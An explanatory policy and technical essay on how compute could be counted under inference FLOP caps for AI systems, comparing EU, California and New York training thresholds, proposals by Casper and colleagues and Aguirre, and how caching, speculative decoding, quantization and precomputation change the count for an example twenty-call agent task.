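Few lower bounds on the number of steps a problem requires have been proved, so theorists have often relied on conjectured ones. Several of these conjectures were disproved in October 2026. One held that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n integers takes about n² steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's model Claude, that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Ignoring constant factors, that is 1.1 percent fewer steps for a list of a million integers, and the list would need more than 10³⁷⁰ integers for the number of steps to halve.

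OpenAI refuted another conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns puzzles with n on/off switches and a list of rules, each of which mentions at most three switches. The task is to find a setting of the switches that satisfies every rule. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts, and the hypothesis was that every method's running time must grow exponentially with n. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) extracts the constants from OpenAI's proof for puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch. It finds that the proof guarantees an improvement over trying every setting only if the number of switches and rules, written in binary, has more than a billion digits. The proof lowers the amount of computation the problem requires in theory, but it doesn't guarantee a saving on any puzzle that anyone could write down.

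These results are weaker evidence against an intrinsic minimum amount of computation than they might seem. The conjectured minimums only reflected people's failure to find faster methods, and the lower bound for sorting still holds. But a regulator who wanted a minimum for a real task would have to rely on the same kind of conjecture.

### Memory in place of time

A program can also avoid work by storing results in advance, as in a code-breaking method Martin Hellman published in 1980. Suppose a cipher has N possible keys and an attacker knows how one chosen message looks after encryption. Trying every key takes up to N encryptions. Hellman's method does about N encryptions beforehand, in long chains. To build a chain, the attacker encrypts the chosen message with one key, turns the result into another key, and repeats, storing only the chain's two ends. To find an unknown key, the attacker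 continues the chain from the intercepted text until reaching a stored end, then recomputes that chain from its start.

With M stored entries and T encryptions per search, the method satisfies

T × M² = N²

A 56-bit cipher has 7.2 × 10¹⁶ keys. With a precomputed table of 1.7 × 10¹¹ entries, each search for a key takes about 1.7 × 10¹¹ encryptions and succeeds more often than not. That is about 400,000 times fewer encryptions than trying every key, but only someone who already has the table can search this way. Prefix caching also stores results to reduce later computation, though on a smaller scale, and distillation also does some of the work in advance.

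Complexity theory calls the general form of this exchange "advice". The program receives an extra string of bits that may depend on the input's length but not on its contents, and nobody counts the work of producing that string. No program can decide for every n whether the nth program on a list of all programs eventually stops. But if the input is a row of n ones, each n has its own input length, so a single bit of advice for that length can be the answer. A language model's weights resemble advice in that they are ready before the question arrives. The example model's weights hold 1.1 × 10¹² bits.

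Huang and Chen describe a program for attention in two dimensions. It builds a table from the keys and values in time nearly proportional to their number, and the time it then takes to process each new query hardly grows with the length of the text. With an ordinary KV cache, each new token still has to attend to every earlier one. The amount of computation in one attention step therefore depends on what the server has prepared, but nobody knows how to make such a table efficient at the dimensions that large models use.

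### Measures for a single answer

Two measures attach a cost to one particular answer instead of a whole problem. Leonid Levin's Kt complexity, from the 1970s, adds the length of a program to the logarithm of its running time. For a string of bits x,

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p in bits + log₂ of the steps p takes), over all programs p that print x

Adding one bit to the program therefore counts as much as doubling its running time. This limits the benefit of storing the answer, since a program that contains a long answer is itself long.

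Charles Bennett's logical depth, introduced in 1988, measures only running time but restricts which programs count. In one common version, the depth of x at significance level s is the number of steps taken by the fastest program that prints x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program. A program that stores x is usually too long to qualify, unless x has no shorter description.

Three strings of a million bits show how the measures differ. The figures are illustrative, and the simulation is one with no known shortcut.

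| String | Shortest program | Steps it takes | Kt | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 100 bits | 10⁶ | about 120 | Low |
| Result of a long simulation | 1,000 bits | 10¹⁵ | about 1,050 | High |
| Random bits | 1,000,000 bits | 10⁶ | about 1,000,020 | Low |

Depth is closer to the everyday idea of work. The random string is easy to print, although it is hard to describe. The simulation's result takes a long time to compute even though its description is short.

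Neither measure gives a useful figure for the computation the twenty-call task requires, because both are lowest for a program that prints the text without running the model. The model's 10,000 output tokens come from a vocabulary of 128,000, so a program can print them with about 170,000 bits. A program that contained the example model would need more than a trillion.

A version of Kt that takes the model and the outside text as given, without counting their bits, avoids this. If the model decodes greedily and the instructions for running it take 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 1,056, because log₂(6.93 × 10¹⁶) is about 56. Perfect prefix caching cuts the FLOPs to a thirteenth but lowers this total by less than 4, so the measure is too coarse for a cap.

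Both measures are also impractical to calculate. Finding a string's logical depth requires knowing the length of its shortest program, and no general method can decide whether a shorter program that is still running will ever stop and print the string. Kt is computable in principle, because a program that prints the string directly limits the length and running time of the programs that need checking, which leaves a finite number. For a string of 170,000 bits, though, that limit allows about 2¹⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps.

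### What stays fixed for a language model

Language model researchers make more modest claims about what is intrinsic. In their paper on speculative decoding, Leviathan and colleagues call the acceptance rate α "an intrinsic property of the models and the task". They contrast it with c, the ratio of the draft model's time per pass to the target model's, which depends on hardware and software.

The contrast is sound, but the models matter as much as the task. In the earlier example with "sat" and "ran", the software keeps 70 percent of the draft model's guesses. A different draft model would change that rate, and the user's choice of decoding method can too. With greedy decoding, the target model always outputs its likelier word, "sat", and the draft model always guesses "ran", so the software keeps none of the guesses.

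Hardware also indirectly affects the amount of arithmetic, because an operator uses c to choose the number of guesses. Suppose α is 0.8 and the draft does a hundredth of the target's arithmetic per token. Under Leviathan and colleagues' formula, decoding is fastest with eight guesses per round if c is 0.05 and four if c is 0.2. With the same models, text and acceptance rate, eight guesses multiply the decode operations by 2.1 and four multiply them by 1.5.

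A reference count avoids these problems because it depends only on the model, the tokens and the formula. But it counts the operations in one algorithm, schoolbook matrix multiplication with a particular set of weights, applied to a particular text. It doesn't account for faster ways of computing the same result or for the work that went into the weights.

The count also depends on how a developer represents the model's weights. Suppose a matrix of 8,192 × 8,192 numbers equals the product of two thinner ones, 8,192 × 1,024 and 1,024 × 8,192. Applying the full matrix to one token takes 67 million multiply-adds, while applying the two thinner ones in turn takes 17 million and gives the same output, apart from rounding. A developer could also add 70 billion zero weights to a 70-billion-weight model, which would double the 2N count without changing any answer.

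Finally, the formula depends on the number of tokens, and most of those tokens don't come from the task itself. A request to fix a bug doesn't determine how many files the agent will read or how long it will reason before it edits one. The agent's reference count can only be estimated until it has finished, and another model that fixes the same bug will have a different count.

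## What do existing laws and proposals count?

A task has no fixed operation count, so a law that uses an operation count has to specify which operations to include. The European Union, California and New York have done this, but only for training. A developer may exceed the thresholds in these laws, but must then do more to assess risks, publish information and report incidents. A few proposals would go further and limit inference directly.

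### The thresholds in late 2026

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), in the version of 27 July 2026, keeps that figure. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than its count suggests, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. A wrong count therefore does limited damage, because other evidence can correct it, which a hard cap would not allow.

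Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also requires the Commission to update the threshold when technology makes this necessary. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

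California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

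The first version of New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, had a different test. A summary on JD Supra describes a threshold of 10²⁶ operations combined with a computing cost above $100 million. The act also covered models distilled from such a model at a computing cost above $5 million. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced that text with the definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which matches California's and has no distillation clause. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

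The two state laws count "integer or floating-point" operations, so a developer cannot escape them by training in integers. The EU threshold mentions only floating-point operations. Unlike the US export rules for chips, none of the three laws gives less weight to operations on shorter numbers.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU threshold with a revoked US executive order and the United Kingdom's voluntary code, and finds that none of them attaches an obligation to inference compute. The same is true of the California and New York definitions, which the paper does not cover.

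### How the EU counts training

In July 2025 the Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025). It follows them when enforcing the Act, but they don't bind the courts. In the annex, the Commission asks providers to count all computation that contributed to a model's capabilities, and lists exceptions.

A provider can estimate the total with either of two formulas. The hardware-based formula multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved, which gives something close to an executed count. The architecture-based formula, which for dense language models is 6 × parameters × training tokens, gives a reference count. The Commission accepts either estimate if it is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. Its April draft, *Targeted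 consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (European Commission, 2025), had accepted approximations that changed the result by less than 5 percent.

The wider margin is large enough to cover recomputation in training, which adds at most a third to the hardware's work. Providers may leave this extra work out of the figure they report. If a provider includes it by accident, the excess is at most a quarter of the reported figure, which is still within the margin.

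The Commission's architecture-based formula leaves out attention. A footnote says this is safe if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the context length. That looks like a mistake, because Kaplan and colleagues, whom the footnote cites, gave the condition for the model's width, not its number of parameters. For the example model, the width condition requires contexts well below 98,000 tokens, whereas the Commission's version would allow hundreds of billions of tokens. The error matters little when training texts are short, but anyone who applied the rule to long-running agents could leave out most of the agents' arithmetic.

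### Inference inside the training count

The EU count includes some inference. When a developer trains a model on synthetic data that isn't public, the forward passes that generated the data count toward the total, even for data the developer discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100.

The FLOP count for those forward passes depends on the serving stack, as it does for any other inference. Suppose a developer uses the example model to write 100 answers of 500 tokens each to the same 10,000-token prompt. A server that reprocesses the prompt for every answer runs 1.05 million tokens through the model, using 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. With prefix caching, it processes the prompt once, for a total of 60,000 tokens and 8.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. Both methods produce the same training data, but the first count is 17.5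 times the second, far outside the 30 percent margin. The annex has no rule for counting shared prompts or the rejected guesses in speculative decoding.

So far this has probably made little difference to the totals. The April draft stated that pretraining still accounted for the vast majority of training computation. The gap will grow if developers spend a larger share of that computation on generated data and reinforcement learning.

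### Should discarded and borrowed work count?

In a 2024 brief on counting compute, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI companies, proposed leaving out recomputation. The counting rules in the Commission's April draft didn't mention recomputation, but the final guidelines exclude it. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue instead for counting all the compute a developer uses on a project, whether or not the finished model strictly needed it. That includes multiplications by zero, because the hardware performs them anyway.

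Their main reason is that developers will exploit any narrow definition. The most important case is what they call the distillation loophole, in which a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs and doesn't count the teacher's training. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which its developers distilled in part from DeepSeek-R1. V3's widely quoted $6 million budget excludes R1's training.

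Casper and colleagues suggest two exceptions to what developers must count. Developers could leave out work done solely to reduce risks to society, so that the count doesn't discourage safety testing. They could also leave out whatever went into free, openly available resources, partly because records of how people made them are often unreliable. A regulator could still count resources the same developer had released recently, for example in the previous six months, to stop it from publishing a half-finished model just to get it exempted.

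| Work | EU guidelines, July 2025 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | May leave out | Count |
| Discarded samples of private synthetic data | Count | Count |
| Failed experiments | May leave out | Count discarded branches of the project |
| Training a private teacher | May leave out | Count |
| Training someone else's open teacher | May leave out | May leave out |
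| Public synthetic data | May leave out | May leave out, unless the developer released it recently |
| Safety testing | May leave out | May leave out if it only reduces risk |

The fourth row seems to have changed during 2025. Casper and colleagues cite the Commission's draft as support for including teachers in the count, but the final guidelines list the training of "parent model(s) used in distillation" among the exceptions. However, a law-firm article, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), interprets the guidelines as requiring providers of distilled or quantized models to count the original model's training. This interpretation is plausible for quantization, because a quantized model reuses the original weights and the annex counts the training that produced reused weights, but for distillation it is hard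 to reconcile with the list of exceptions.

Lawmakers use training computation as a rough measure of what a model can do. Excluding recomputation makes the measure slightly better, because recomputation adds little to the count and nothing to the model's abilities. Excluding a teacher's training makes it worse, because that training contributes to the student's abilities and can be many times larger than the student's own. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 10²⁶ FLOPs, keeps it private, and uses 10²⁴ to train a student, including the computation for generating the teacher's answers. Under the guidelines, the student counts as 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU threshold. Under Casper and colleagues' principles, it counts as just over 10²⁶. The Commission could still designate the student on the basis of its capabilities if someone noticed them.

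Counting the teacher doesn't fully close the loophole, though. If another company had published the teacher's weights, the student would have the same abilities but count as 10²⁴ under both approaches.

### The same rules applied to inference

Neither the Commission nor Casper and colleagues wrote their rules to limit inference, so applying them there is an extrapolation. The Commission's exception for recomputation would most naturally cover a KV cache that the server evicts and later rebuilds, since the server evicts it to save memory. An agent's count would then be the same whether or not its user pauses long enough for the cache to be evicted. But the rule on discarded samples would count the rejected guesses in speculative decoding, because they are also by-products of the text the model keeps.

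Casper and colleagues' approach would count all of this work, along with the blank tokens that pad a batch. This makes sense in training, where the developer controls the hardware and could otherwise leave out real work by labeling it "recomputation", for example. In inference, much of the extra work results from other customers' traffic, so the user can't control it and the provider can't predict it. It is also hard to measure from standard GPU records.

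Casper and colleagues would let developers use reasonable estimates, backed by an itemized report that an auditor could check. For inference, providers' usage figures already supply part of such a report by separating cached from uncached input tokens, but outsiders would need a way to verify them.

The exemption for open resources would create a loophole. If an operator published the stored keys and values for a large set of reference documents, then after six months anyone could load them and skip the prefill, and the computation behind them would not count toward anyone's total. The same would apply to a published set of worked solutions.

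Even private work can be left out of a count that covers one task at a time. An agent could use 10¹⁸ FLOPs on a problem, save its conclusions in a 1,000-token file and stop. A second agent would receive the file as ordinary outside data, and the example model would need only 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs to read it. To prevent this, a counting rule has to require tracing where the input came from.

### Counting everything that affected the answer

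Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes a definition that does trace inputs. In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines the "compute causal graph" of an output as every digital computation whose result, if different, could have changed the output. This includes running the model, training it and preparing its training data. If another model wrote some of that data, the graph includes that model's computation too. The tracing stops where a person has significantly changed the input.

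From this, Aguirre derives three quantities:

- Training Compute is everything in the causal graph of a trained model. For a distilled model, it includes the teacher's training.
- Output Compute is everything in the causal graph of one output, including the Training Compute of every model involved.
- Inference Compute Rate is the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time since the last one.

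One proposal would limit training to 10²⁷ FLOPs and inference to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A system running at the inference limit would need 116 days to perform as many operations as the largest permitted training run. An international agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved.

Output Compute includes training, but neither limit applies to Output Compute. The inference limit applies to the rate, which includes only the additional work for the next output. The rate excludes the training behind a model because that training is the same for every output. A highly distilled student could therefore run at a low rate, and its teacher would matter only for the training limit. Work saved in a file would likewise be included in the Output Compute of whatever used it, but not in the rate at the time of use.

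For a system running steadily, Aguirre approximates the rate by the total speed of the computers that run it. A limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s equals the rated 16-bit speed of about 101,000 H100s, or the 8-bit speed of half as many. If the limit applied to rated speed, it would limit hardware, and changes in caching or speculative decoding would not affect it. If it applied to operations performed, an operator could run many more chips, because decode leaves most of their arithmetic capacity idle. With 32 users in a batch and only the weights counted, the example model would use about a tenth of an H100's rated speed, so the same limit would allow nearly a million chips.

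The causal graph is also hard to draw in practice. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. Aguirre's definition has no such exemption, so the count for a model trained on web pages could include part of the computation of every chatbot whose text appeared on them. Batching raises another problem, because other customers' requests in the same batch can occasionally change the next word. Aguirre wants a computation included unless there is a clear reason to think it had no effect, which, read strictly, would put other customers' work into the graph of a user's answer. Batch-invariant kernels would remove that link.

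Whether discarded work counts seems to depend on whether a person or a program discards it. If a developer trains several models and a person picks one, the others don't count. If a program picks one, its computations could have changed the output, so the discarded models would seem to belong in the graph. Rejected guesses in speculative decoding would count for the same reason.

### A threshold that depends on use

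In his 2025 article on inference scaling, Ord objects to counting inference toward a model's threshold because the result would depend on how people use the model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, half the EU threshold, and a law adds inference to that total. If users ran only twenty-call tasks, the model would cross the threshold after about 72 million tasks without prefix caching, or about 916 million with perfect caching. The model would be no more capable then than on its first day, and the developer couldn't have known the date in advance. Such a law would fit poorly with California's requirement to consider whether developers can tell early that they are covered.

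A limit on each task would avoid adding up unrelated uses. But it would regulate the operator or the user instead of the developer, and it would need a definition of where one task ends and the next begins.

The argument for including inference is that training thresholds alone miss part of what makes a system capable. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training FLOPs in a single pass might require only 10²⁴ if the model could sample repeatedly or reason for longer. Ruiloba Portilla's estimate of the trade-off implies that this 100-fold cut in training would take roughly 600 times as much inference, and plateaus in the same benchmark data suggest that many models couldn't make use of the extra inference. Replacing a smaller amount of training with inference is more realistic, and a training threshold would miss that too.

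Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, but doesn't propose a numerical cap. Ansari finds that fifteen of the twenty rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. The ratings measure whether the technology exists, not whether it would work as regulation. A second rater checked seven of the ratings, agreed with five and differed by one step on the other two.

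Ansari also tested the mechanisms against different kinds of adversary, and concluded that they are ready only if the provider cooperates and users have low to medium capability. No mechanism was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings rest only on evidence from commercial services. In 4-bit form, a 7-billion-parameter student model takes up less than 4 gigabytes, so a user can run it on an ordinary laptop, with no provider to count the operations.

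## How would different definitions of a cap treat the same task?

Suppose a law capped each task at an arbitrary 10¹⁶ floating-point operations. The twenty-call task could fall above or below that cap, depending on how the server works and what the law counts. The task's counts below are original calculations based on the imaginary 70-billion-parameter model, not measurements or published results. They include only the weights term unless stated otherwise.

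At 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token, the cap allows about 71,400 token passes. Without prefix caching, a server needs 495,000 passes for the whole task, or 6.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. The first five calls use 67,500 passes, so the agent reaches the cap and has to stop during its sixth call, while the model is still processing the prompt. With perfect prefix caching, all 20 calls take 5.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, and the agent finishes with almost half its allowance unused. Adding speculative decoding with the earlier example's settings (five guesses per round and an acceptance rate of 0.8) raises the total to about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, and the agent still finishes. All three servers run the same model and give the same output, apart from rounding effects.

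A fourth server uses caching and speculation, and computes in 4-bit numbers. It also performs 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, provided the quantized model writes as much text and accepts as many guesses. Its answers can match the other servers' answers in quality, but not exactly.

### Five definitions

The table applies five definitions to the complete task. In the bit-weighted count, a 16-bit operation counts as one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. The count of "distinct" tokens includes each position in the text only once, when it first appears. The causal total adds all the earlier computation behind the answer, including a share of training. In this example, the model took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train and performs a billion tasks, so each task's share of training is 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs.

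| What the cap counts | No prefix caching | Perfect caching | Caching and speculation | Caching and speculation in 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed operations | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ | 5.5 × 10¹⁵ | 6.4 × 10¹⁵ | 6.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Executed operations, weighted by bits | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ | 5.5 × 10¹⁵ | 6.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Reference count, every token in every call | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ |
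| Reference count, each distinct token once | 5.5 × 10¹⁵ | 5.5 × 10¹⁵ | 5.5 × 10¹⁵ | 5.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Causal total | 7.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1.05 × 10¹⁶ | 1.14 × 10¹⁶ | 1.14 × 10¹⁶ |

A cap of 10¹⁶ lets every server finish under the fourth definition and none under the third or fifth. If the agent could continue in the same pattern past its twentieth call, the cap would allow anywhere from 2 to 152 calls.

If the cap counts **executed operations**, the agent could complete 5 calls without caching, 41 with perfect caching, and 34 with caching and speculation. This cap rewards good caching, discourages speculation, and allows more calls whenever serving software improves. An operator can get around it by doing work before the task officially starts, and outsiders would struggle to notice. *Budget-Constrained Embodied Perception* (2026) could account exactly for tokens but not for FLOPs, because it used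 models through a provider's interface that hid the serving stack, batching and quantization. Draft models are even harder to track. Ansari considered draft-model accounting as a way to monitor inference but dropped it because none of the four providers surveyed offered it.

Under a cap on **bit-weighted operations**, the 4-bit server could complete 152 calls, or about 70 if attention over the growing text is included. This definition rewards low precision. Most of the resulting drift would come from the move from 16 bits to 4, which gives a factor of four, because accuracy suffers below 4 bits. An operator could cheat by reporting the width of the stored weights when the chip multiplies in 16 bits.

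**Every token in every call.** Any server could complete 5 calls. The operator gains nothing under the cap by changing the serving stack, and the user can work out the charge in advance. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) uses a budget of this kind. Before each call, its software counts the tokens in the prompt, reserves room for the longest permitted answer, and refuses the call if the total would exceed the budget. (It weights an input token at 0.17 of an output token, following prices, although both take about the same arithmetic.)

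The definition favors agents that make fewer, larger calls. If the agent made two tool requests at a time and finished in ten calls, it would process nearly the same text but use only 245,000 tokens, about half as many. Better models would make the cap less restrictive, but better serving software wouldn't. An operator could also switch to a smaller model or replace the history with a short summary.

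**If the cap counts each distinct token once**, any server could complete 41 calls. Rereading the agent's history would use none of the cap, so repeated attempts would use little of it. Starting from the 38,500-token prompt of the last call, the cap would allow 65 different 500-token answers, whereas counting every token in every call would allow one. But the chip still does some work for the old text. In *Token-as-a-Utility*, Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026) calculate that when a small Llama model writes 420 tokens, a cached input token takes 64 percent as much of the machine's resources as a new one.

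In *The Organization of Inference*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested agents on 40 software problems with a budget that counted only new text. Agents that started work directly solved 59.6 percent with a budget of either 12,000 or 24,000 tokens, and mostly stayed well below both limits. Agents that first had to plan without seeing the problem solved 36.2 percent with the smaller budget and 51.2 percent with the larger one, so the same cap can limit one way of working without affecting another.

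Under a **causal total**, the agent could complete 2 calls without caching and 17 with it. Each task's share of the training compute falls as the model does more tasks, so this definition favors popular models. At 100 million tasks the share would be 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the agent couldn't complete even one call under the cap. At 10 billion it would be 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and every server with caching could finish the task. Counting all of the training toward each answer, as Aguirre does for Output Compute in *Keep the Future Human*, removes the effect of popularity. But every task then counts as about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the total could hardly distinguish a one-word answer from a month of work. The cached and uncached runs would differ by one part in 80 million.

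The token-based definitions give very different totals for the coding-agent logs that Zhu and colleagues collected. Counting every token in every call gives 55.1 billion tokens. The servers processed about 2.5 billion, including output, and roughly 0.6 billion were distinct. The first and last counts differ by a factor of more than 80, compared with 13 in the twenty-call task, because real sessions resend much longer histories.

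### Shared prompts and earlier caches

Suppose 1,000 users run tasks like the example, all with the same 10,000-token opening. A server with a lasting cache processes the opening once, for 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. A law could assign this work in several ways:

| Who pays for the opening | First user's task | Each later task | Total charged for the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user who triggers the work | 5.5 × 10¹⁵ | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
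| All users equally | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Every user in full | 5.5 × 10¹⁵ | 5.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |

Counting the cached computation only toward the first user's task would encourage operators to fill the cache with a dummy request. Splitting it equally among users makes the first user's share depend on how many come later, so nobody can calculate that share in time to enforce a cap. Counting it in full for every user counts the same work 1,000 times. That would be wrong for a limit on a company's total computation, but it suits a cap on each task, which is meant to limit the computation used to produce one answer.

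A cache from an earlier task raises the same problem. Suppose the user asks a follow-up question after the twentieth call, adding 1,000 tokens and getting a 500-token answer. With the cache intact, the server executes 2.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. Counting every token gives 5.7 × 10¹⁵. Counting distinct tokens gives either figure, depending on whether the follow-up legally counts as part of the old task. The causal total, excluding any share of training, is 5.7 × 10¹⁵ if the first task ran with perfect caching and 7.5 × 10¹⁶ if it ran with none.

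An operator could exploit this by declaring each call a separate task. With caching, the largest of the 20 calls would take only 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. Counting every token makes splitting less effective, because each call's total includes the whole history again, but the largest call would still count as only 5.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. Real work also has no obvious boundary between tasks. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, a user's request led to about nine model calls on average, and a session contained about nine requests. One session in a hundred had 137 requests or more, so a cap per request would give such a session at least 137 separate allowances.

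*Part II* of a report on hardware safeguards (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how chips could keep a causal tally across tasks. A secure device on each chip logs the operations of every chip that could have influenced its data, and sends the log with any data it passes on. The log keeps each chip's count separate to avoid double counting. If one chip performs 2,000 FLOPs, a second adds 1,000 and the result returns to the first, a single running total would count the first chip's 2,000 twice and give 5,000 instead of 3,000. A log for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes.

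Petrie and Aarne designed the tally for training, and its weak point is outside data, which could hide the results of uncounted work. They suggest having an auditor certify such data or having the system delay its use. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOPs per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷. Neither remedy suits an agent, which needs search results promptly. Petrie and Aarne would also allow small amounts of unexplained data if the device logged the volume, but 1,000 tokens of notes from a huge earlier computation take up only about 2 kilobytes.

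### Thinking before the question arrives

A model can also do much of its reasoning before it receives the question. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, tested this by splitting mathematics problems into a context and a question. In one problem, the context describes a game where two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. The question, which comes later, is how many stack sizes up to 2,024 allow the second player to force a win.

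In the first phase, the model receives only the context, c. It draws inferences from c, predicts likely questions, and writes a new version, c′. In the second phase, it receives c′ with the question and answers with a much smaller reasoning budget. On both school-level and competition problems, the models needed about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. More computation in the first phase raised accuracy by up to 13 percent on the school-level problems and 18 percent on the competition problems.

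The method worked best when the context made the question easy to predict. It saved less on a set of software tasks, at most about a third of the later tokens. When the budget after the question was large, ordinary reasoning did slightly better on the school-level problems and could also do better on the software tasks.

Thinking in advance doesn't necessarily reduce the total arithmetic. Lin and colleagues found that with ten questions per context, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5. But they priced a token written after the question at ten times one written before it, because fast responses cost more to serve. Counting operations would give both tokens equal weight. If each answer needs a fifth of its usual tokens, ten questions save the equivalent of eight ordinary answers, so the advance thinking must use fewer tokens than that to reduce the total. If the same fivefold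 saving applied in the ten-question test, the 2.5-fold drop in cost would imply that the advance thinking was as long as 20 ordinary answers, and the total number of tokens would more than double.

Suppose the example model read its 10,000-token opening in advance and wrote 100,000 tokens of reasoning about it. This would take 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, more than the whole cap. If the opening then included notes from that reasoning and the twenty-call task ran as usual, the task would still count as 5.5 × 10¹⁵ executed operations, because only the causal total would include the earlier work.

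Later methods use the time an agent spends waiting for its tools. *IdleSpec* (2026) has the model draft plans during each wait, some assuming the tool will succeed and others assuming it will fail. The model uses the drafts as suggestions once the result arrives. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the middle difficulty level of GAIA, a test of general assistants.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens written while waiting | Other tokens written |
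|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 26.4% | 0 | 7,126 |
| Planning after each result | 32.2% | 0 | 12,234 |
| Sleep-time compute | 21.3% | 3,393 | 7,048 |
| IdleSpec | 31.8% | 5,284 | 5,966 |

IdleSpec nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary planning with a similar total. Under a cap that excluded work done during waits, it would appear to use the least compute of any method, although it wrote 58 percent more tokens than the ordinary agent. Sleep-time compute lowered accuracy here, apparently because the small model's wrong guesses about the future misled it. A count of all executed operations would include the work done during waits, because the waits fall within the task.

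An operator can even prepare complete answers. *Accelerating LLM Inference with Precomputed Query Storage* (2025) describes generating answers to likely questions with a powerful model and looking them up later, which removes nearly all inference at question time. *Attention Once Is All You Need* (2026) uses idle GPU time to answer registered questions again whenever the data changes, and *PerCache* (2026) predicts a phone user's questions and fills a cache for them. If a server prepares 100 answers and the user asks for one, the other 99 have no effect on the result, so even under the causal definition, the computation spent on them would not count toward any task.

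### The case against FLOP caps

Regulators would cap computation to limit what AI systems can do. In the twenty-call task, the cap on executed operations stopped one agent and let another finish, though both used the same model on the same text and were equally dangerous. To let the uncached agent finish, the regulator would have to raise the cap to 6.9 × 10¹⁶ operations, which would let an operator with perfect caching do nearly 13 such tasks. Operators could fit more under the cap by running the model's reasoning in advance or distilling the model, and software progress would let them fit more each year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Sara Hooker's similar argument against fixed training thresholds, which she calls "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

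A better way of measuring each request can't fully solve this. Aun and colleagues prove that, when users share a batch, no measure can have all of these properties:

- The charges for separate requests add up to the charge for the group.
- A request's charge doesn't depend on other users' traffic.
- The total exactly matches the resources the machine used.

The proof compares serving identical requests together and serving them one at a time. The first two properties require the totals to be equal, but serving the requests together uses fewer resources because they share each reading of the weights.

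The theorem concerns memory traffic, and batching doesn't reduce arithmetic in the same way. But prefix caching creates the same conflict for FLOPs. When two customers send the same 10,000-token prompt, the server processes 10,000 tokens in total if it keeps the cache between requests and 20,000 if it doesn't. Assigning each customer a fixed number of FLOPs can't match both totals.

### Testing the replies

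Defenders of a cap can argue that it only needs to be accurate to an order of magnitude. Differences between reasonably well-run servers mostly stay within that range, but separate effects multiply and can together exceed it. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, keeping caches for a minute instead of an hour raises the tokens processed, including output, almost ninefold. In Aun and colleagues' simulation of customers sharing a service, charging by raw tokens mispriced them by a factor of up to 7.4, while a fixed formula for each model reduced this to 2.4. In the twenty-call task, caching, speculation and 4-bit arithmetic together change the bit-weighted count by a factor of 44.

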